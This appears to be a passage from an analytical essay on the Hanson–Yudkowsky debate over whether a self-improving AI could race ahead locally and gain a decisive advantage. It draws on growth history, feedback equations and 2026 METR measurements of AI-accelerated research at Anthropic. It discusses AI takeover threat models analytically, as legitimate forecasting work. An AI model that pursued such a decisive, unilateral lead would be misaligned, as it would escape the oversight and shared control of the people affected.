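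In 2011, after the debate, Hanson also argued from the history of computing that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. He now named computing power, alongside content, as the main source of a future superintelligence's abilities.

Hanson extended the list in his book on emulations, *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. It gives fifteen reasons to doubt a local takeoff. Hanson wrote that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, that new architectures were increasingly rare, that better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. A reader complained that the underlying citations didn't support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

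The next year, Yudkowsky found a counterexample in DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of the Go program had learned partly from expert games. The new one learned only by playing against itself and exceeded human ability after three days. It was also simpler, using one neural network where earlier versions had used two. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got a stronger player. He had expected that the need for accumulated content would do little to prevent rapid progress, and in this case it didn't prevent it at all. DeepMind also hadn't needed a market of specialized suppliers.

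Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another of the simple, general tools that computer science had long produced, which beat people at particular tasks such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Architecture can matter a great deal in a simple tool, he said, but software that does many things is usually a complicated combination of tools, in which detail matters more. He later compared AlphaGo Zero to one large earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes occur, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

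Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can create unlimited practice games for itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged this but noted that people had still taken centuries to learn the game. The result shows that an AI can learn without human content where it can check its own success. It is weaker evidence about law or management, where there is no quick test of success.

In February 2019 Hanson discussed AI sold as services in *How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson 2019). He recalled that Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to put a monopolist in charge of every industry, and that many people had found this plausible. That September, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave his evidence that advances come mostly in small lumps. Citations of research papers follow much the same distribution in every field, and the few most-cited papers get a fairly small share of the total.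 Locomotives also improved mostly in small steps. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

Citations are a doubtful measure of an innovation's impact, because a method that multiplies what machines can do may not get proportionally more mentions from researchers. Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence.

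### The record of deep learning

Deep learning, in which developers train large neural networks on large amounts of data, has since produced the most capable AI systems. Neither man had favoured this route. In December 2008, Yudkowsky listed ways people convinced themselves they could build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to raise venture capital, buy a supercomputer that matched the brain's speed, and run the best available neural network on it. The leading companies later did something fairly close to this. That same week in 2008, Hanson wrote that getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture was "pure fantasy".

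A language model comes close to what Hanson ruled out. Its developer starts with a network of random numbers and adjusts them until the network is good at predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. The developer doesn't type in facts the way Lenat's team did, but the text contains the knowledge, arguments and habits of thought of the people who wrote it. Hanson was wrong about how an AI would get its content but largely right that the content would have to come from us. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person, but these models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

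Hanson also foresaw that AI systems would become more alike. Most leading language models use versions of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Open-weight models and distillation let developers build on what a rival's model has learned.

Yudkowsky's account of the apple is still a good description of what happens inside these systems. An engineer usually can't take one model's knowledge of medicine and insert it into a model of another design, so the second model has to learn from examples. But he underestimated how much a model could learn that way. Both models read and write human language, so one can learn from the other's answers without sharing any of its internal concepts, and the barrier he described hasn't kept improvements local.

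Yudkowsky was more accurate about generality. In 2008 he doubted that anyone could build an AI to replace people in a job like biological research unless it could also learn many other jobs. Hanson told AI Impacts that intelligence consists of many tools, few of them fully general. Today one model can translate, write software and discuss a medical diagnosis, and its developer uses much the same training method for all of these. Hanson may still be right about what the training produces, since a simple method can give a network many specialized skills.

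This weakens the link between content and an economy-wide takeoff. Hanson assumed that if ability came from a mass of small pieces, it would also come from many developers. A single company can now collect most of the pieces at once by training on what humanity has already written. It needs a lot of computing power, but it doesn't need content from its rivals. Developers also train models by trial and error on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In those fields, a model can generate some of its own content, as AlphaGo Zero did.

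In 2017 Yudkowsky said that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because reality was more extreme than his position. Four years later he wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. This supports him on speed, but not on his view that progress would come mainly from deep insights, since so much of it came from larger networks, more data and more computing power.

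The transformer is the best candidate for a big architectural insight, and it appeared only a year after Hanson wrote that new architectures were becoming rare. Google published it, and OpenAI and others built on it. If one team had kept it secret for several years, the result might have been much closer to the scenario Yudkowsky feared. Leading developers now disclose much less about how they make their best models, so the next insight of that size may take longer to spread.

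## What do past jumps in economic growth suggest about the next one?

Hanson's doubts about a takeover came only partly from AI research. He also looked at the last few jumps in economic growth, and asked how much faster growth became and how much more the first adopters gained than everyone else.

### From foraging to industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models the world's total output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so Hanson used figures that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population estimates. Until recently most people lived near subsistence, so a more productive economy mainly fed more people. Hanson found that three growth modes fit the figures well. The table compares the doubling times in his preferred model with the rounder ones in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article.

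| Growth mode | Doubling time, 2008 article | Speed-up | Doubling time, preferred model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The speed-up for foraging compares it with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.

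The simplest forecast assumes that the next jump will be about as large as the last two, which sped up growth by factors of 250 and 60. Dividing the current doubling time of fifteen years by these factors gives about three weeks and three months. Hanson guessed a shorter time, a week to a month, probably because he thought the change to industry was unfinished. He wrote in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. Dividing 6.3 years by the same factors gives 9 to 38 days, which is close to his guess.

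Using the speed-ups from his preferred model, Hanson estimated that the economy would next double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, and called this a "remarkably precise estimate". It is much less precise than it looks, because only two of the 54 data points are older than 10,000 BC and the forecast is based on only three jumps. For the first jump, the earlier growth rate is measured in brain size instead of economic output.

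The forecast also depends on the choice of model. Hanson's paper describes a second model, a simple sum of four exponentials, whose average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the one he preferred. The second model gave possible doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. So two models that fit the past almost equally well give doubling times from under three weeks to four years. Output actually grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. When Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900, the second predicted 35-fold growth over that period and the preferred one 22-fold.

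The timing of the next jump is just as uncertain. In 2008, Hanson counted nine doublings of the economy under foraging, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so a new growth mode already seemed overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the earlier era of brain growth did, the next mode arrives around 2075. In November 2008, Hanson estimated a 25% to 50% chance that the pattern would not continue.

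Hanson had a reason to expect machine intelligence to cause the next jump. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a technology that replaces human labour affects nearly everything. Firms could make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, and Hanson suggested that this alone might double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of workers would then fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a larger computer industry would cut that cost faster still. None of this requires machines to become cleverer than people. If the change were as gradual as the industrial revolution, he expected output to start doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and perhaps to grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

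Hanson relied on property rights to keep the peace, but growth that fast would leave courts and legislatures little time to adapt. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting work early on new institutions, including rights for digital beings and rules for property claims in space.

### Who gained from the earlier jumps?

Hanson thought each jump in growth had produced less inequality between early adopters and everyone else than the one before. Early humans displaced their rivals. About half of farming's spread came from foragers copying their neighbours. Industry made northern Europe rich without giving any one city, such as Edinburgh, power over the rest. He thought this was mainly because know-how had become easier to copy.

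*Outside View of Singularity* gives three reasons for the trend. The first is that each later group of pioneers had fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. If pioneers keep their lead for a tenth of a doubling time and a human generation lasts 25 years, foraging pioneers have about 900 generations, farmers have fewer than four, and industrialists have a small fraction of one. The second reason is that when groups can't share information, a new idea can spread only if the people who hold it displace the others. The third is that groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little compared with the rest of Western Europe.

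Hanson admitted that the first reason depends on how long a generation lasts, and for digital minds it works against his argument. If copying a mind takes an hour, a doubling time of two weeks contains 336 generations, far more than farmers had in 900 years.

A reader of the post challenged the second reason. Others can watch farmers and factory owners work, but an AI company can keep its code on its own servers, where rivals would find it extremely hard to figure out how the code works. Information leaks weaken this objection but don't eliminate it.

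The third reason depends on who counts as the pioneer. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe as a whole gained substantially compared with outsiders. The gains from the industrial revolution therefore look fairly equal if Britain counts as the pioneer, but much less equal if Western Europe does. With AI, the equivalent of Western Europe might be a few firms in one or two countries. The gains would then reach beyond Yudkowsky's single project, but everyone outside those firms could still gain much less.

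### Which precedents count?

Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong events to study. When he considered major innovations, farming hadn't occurred to him. He was willing to compare self-improving AI with the origin of life, but only as a guide to how large the change would be. He treated the arrival of human minds as another break like the origin of life.

Before life began, nothing in the universe built on its own success. A star that burned longer than others didn't pass that advantage on to later stars. The first molecule that could copy itself changed this, because some copies contained errors, and a few of those errors made the copies better at copying themselves. Every living thing descends from that molecule. Yudkowsky pointed out that it couldn't have traded its improvements, since there was nothing to trade them with.

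Hanson accepted this history, but it doesn't show whether an AI takeoff would be local. The first replicator had no competitors, whereas an AI project starts among people and firms that can study it, copy it or buy from it. The precedent supports Yudkowsky only if rival projects turn out to be nearly as unable to compete as the chemicals around the first replicator were.

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's view against history. He took it to mean that the largest jumps in growth come from a new optimization process, such as natural selection or human culture, and the next largest from improvements to such a process, such as sex, writing and science. If so, the arrival of humans should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson's figures show three jumps of similar size. He added that writing can hardly have caused farming, because few people could write and what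 they wrote didn't help farmers much. Farming seemed to come from a slow accumulation of knowledge about plants and animals, and industry from networks of specialists that only a large, dense economy could support.

Yudkowsky felt that Hanson was reading too much into what he had written. In Yudkowsky's account, farming mattered because it fed many more people and eventually supported cities, where specialists invented writing. Hanson's test also assumes that population and output are the right measures of progress. Yudkowsky was interested in how well a process finds good designs, which might improve enormously long before output does. But nobody has a two-million-year record of that ability, so Yudkowsky's account is much harder to check.

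Yudkowsky also objected that the digital minds in Hanson's forecasts were "black boxes" that never change inside. All of Hanson's data come from economies in which human brains did the research, always at the same speed. Yudkowsky imagined two next inventions, a series of drugs that each add five IQ points and an AI that redesigns itself. He could believe that the drugs would cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years, but he found it absurd to predict the same one-month doubling time for either invention.

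Hanson answered that his estimate averaged over whatever the next big innovation might be, and that he had never claimed all innovations would have the same effect. This is a good defence of the forecast as he made it in 2008, but it also means the forecast becomes less useful as people learn what the innovation is.

A dispute about method lay behind this. Hanson rejected the idea that he was arguing from loose analogies while Yudkowsky studied causes. He wrote that everyone has to ignore some details, and that the skill lies in choosing which. For example, working out how hard a hammer hits requires its length and weight but not its colour. For growth, he trusted the choices economists had already tested.

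Yudkowsky replied that calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" nearly assumes the conclusion. He said one could predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock either from the deaths of other people who drank it or from knowledge of what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method works even for a poison that nobody has taken. But it needs a well-tested theory of the body, and in 2008 nobody had a comparable theory of self-improving minds. In 2013 Hanson added that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over millions of years, yet overall growth had undergone only three large, lasting accelerations. He wanted a specific reason to think that self-modification would cause a fourth.

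*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) casts doubt on a usual assumption in growth economics, that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, grows by a steady percentage. Philippon found that it grows by roughly steady amounts, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that professional forecasts fit this pattern too. These results don't refute Hanson's growth modes, because world output can still double at a steady rate if labour and capital grow. But they suggest that a single smooth industrial mode is too simple, and that what he counted as one may contain several smaller jumps.

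Extrapolating a different trend can also change the answer completely. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, one of the guests, AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, says that Hanson now likes to extrapolate the share of the economy that machines have automated. AI has automated very little so far, so this method puts full automation centuries away. Both guests reject that forecast. They prefer to count the main abilities AI still lacks and consider how quickly it has gained others. If this description of Hanson's approach is correct, he has become much more cautious about timing than in 2008, when he expected emulations in two to six decades.

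### When does feedback explode?

Yudkowsky's equation *dy/dt* = *e*^*y* expresses the disagreement mathematically, where *y* is the time experienced by researchers who run on the computers they improve. Rearranging gives *e*^(−*y*) *dy* = *dt*. Integrating both sides gives −*e*^(−*y*) = *t* − *C*, so *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

Computer speed, *e*^*y*, is then 1/(*C* − *t*). If it starts at 1, *C* is 1. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. If computers double in speed for every two years the researchers experience, one unit is about 2.9 calendar years and the first doubling takes 17 months.

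Nothing physical becomes infinite, so an equation like this must eventually stop applying. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of the same form to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Hanson cited such curves as notorious warnings against taking a model too literally. When he fitted one to his own data, it became infinite in 2004, and its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his growth modes.

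In "Wrapping Up", Hanson explained why he distrusted Yudkowsky's equations. Dozens of factors in a real economy speed each other up, yet the economy as a whole usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns can get a curve that goes to infinity. He wrote that a real foom would require feedback much stronger than everything that works against it.

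A small change to Yudkowsky's equation illustrates the point, though neither man used it. Let *dy/dt* = *e*^((1−*b*)*y*), where *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Speed is still *e*^*y* and starts at 1.

- With *b* = 0 this is Yudkowsky's equation.
- With *b* = 0.5 speed still becomes infinite, but after two units of time instead of one.
- With *b* = 1 the equation is *dy/dt* = 1, so *y* = *t* and speed grows as *e*^*t*, which is ordinary exponential growth.
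- With *b* = 2 speed is 1 + *t*, so it increases by the same amount in each unit of time.

Diminishing returns therefore prevent an explosion only if they are strong enough to bring *b* up to 1. Growth is exactly exponential only when *b* equals 1, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that a moderate pace needs a coincidence. Hanson has to answer empirically that real economies have mostly grown exponentially, whatever the reason. *b* may also change over time as researchers use up the easy improvements or find new kinds.

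Researchers studying AI software often frame the same question in terms of returns to research. Let *r* be the number of times software performance doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If the software does the research and its hardware stays fixed, then *b* = 1/*r*. Progress accelerates towards an explosion if *r* is above 1 and is slower than exponential if *r* is below 1. A shortage of computing power for experiments would make improvements harder to get and so raise *b*.

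Neither Yudkowsky's equation nor the modified one represents individual firms, so the variable *y* could describe one secret project or all the researchers in the world. Which one it describes matters if projects can't learn from each other. Suppose that two isolated projects both follow Yudkowsky's equation and one starts 10% faster. When the leader's speed becomes infinite, the other project is only 11 times as fast as when it started. With exponential growth, the leader would stay exactly 10% ahead. Explosive growth can therefore turn a small lead into a decisive one, but only while the follower learns nothing from the leader.

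### What have people measured?

Nobody could observe this feedback for most of the debate's history. In 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks looking for it inside Anthropic. METR reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

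*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is a weak guide to messier work, and a weaker one to the world output that Hanson's growth modes describe.

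A single doubling of the pace doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. A discussion of a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa gives an example of a bottleneck. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if AI makes coding instantaneous, they can at most double their output, because the other work then fills all their time. Hanson made a similar point in 2008, writing that most tasks in an economy complement each other.

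Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR has not yet seen bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation assumes that *b* in the modified equation stays below 1. METR's findings are compatible with that assumption but cover too short a period to establish it.

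Cotra also judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed they posed little risk of catastrophe.

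These findings support Yudkowsky's view that AI can speed up the work of improving AI. They provide less evidence about whether one company will keep the benefit. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic may therefore be speeding up more than its rivals, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm this.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also bear on locality. The report explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could use what it has learned, which fits Hanson's view that improvements carry over from one project to another. But Hanson's argument also requires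 the improvements to spread, and here a leading company is deliberately withholding them.
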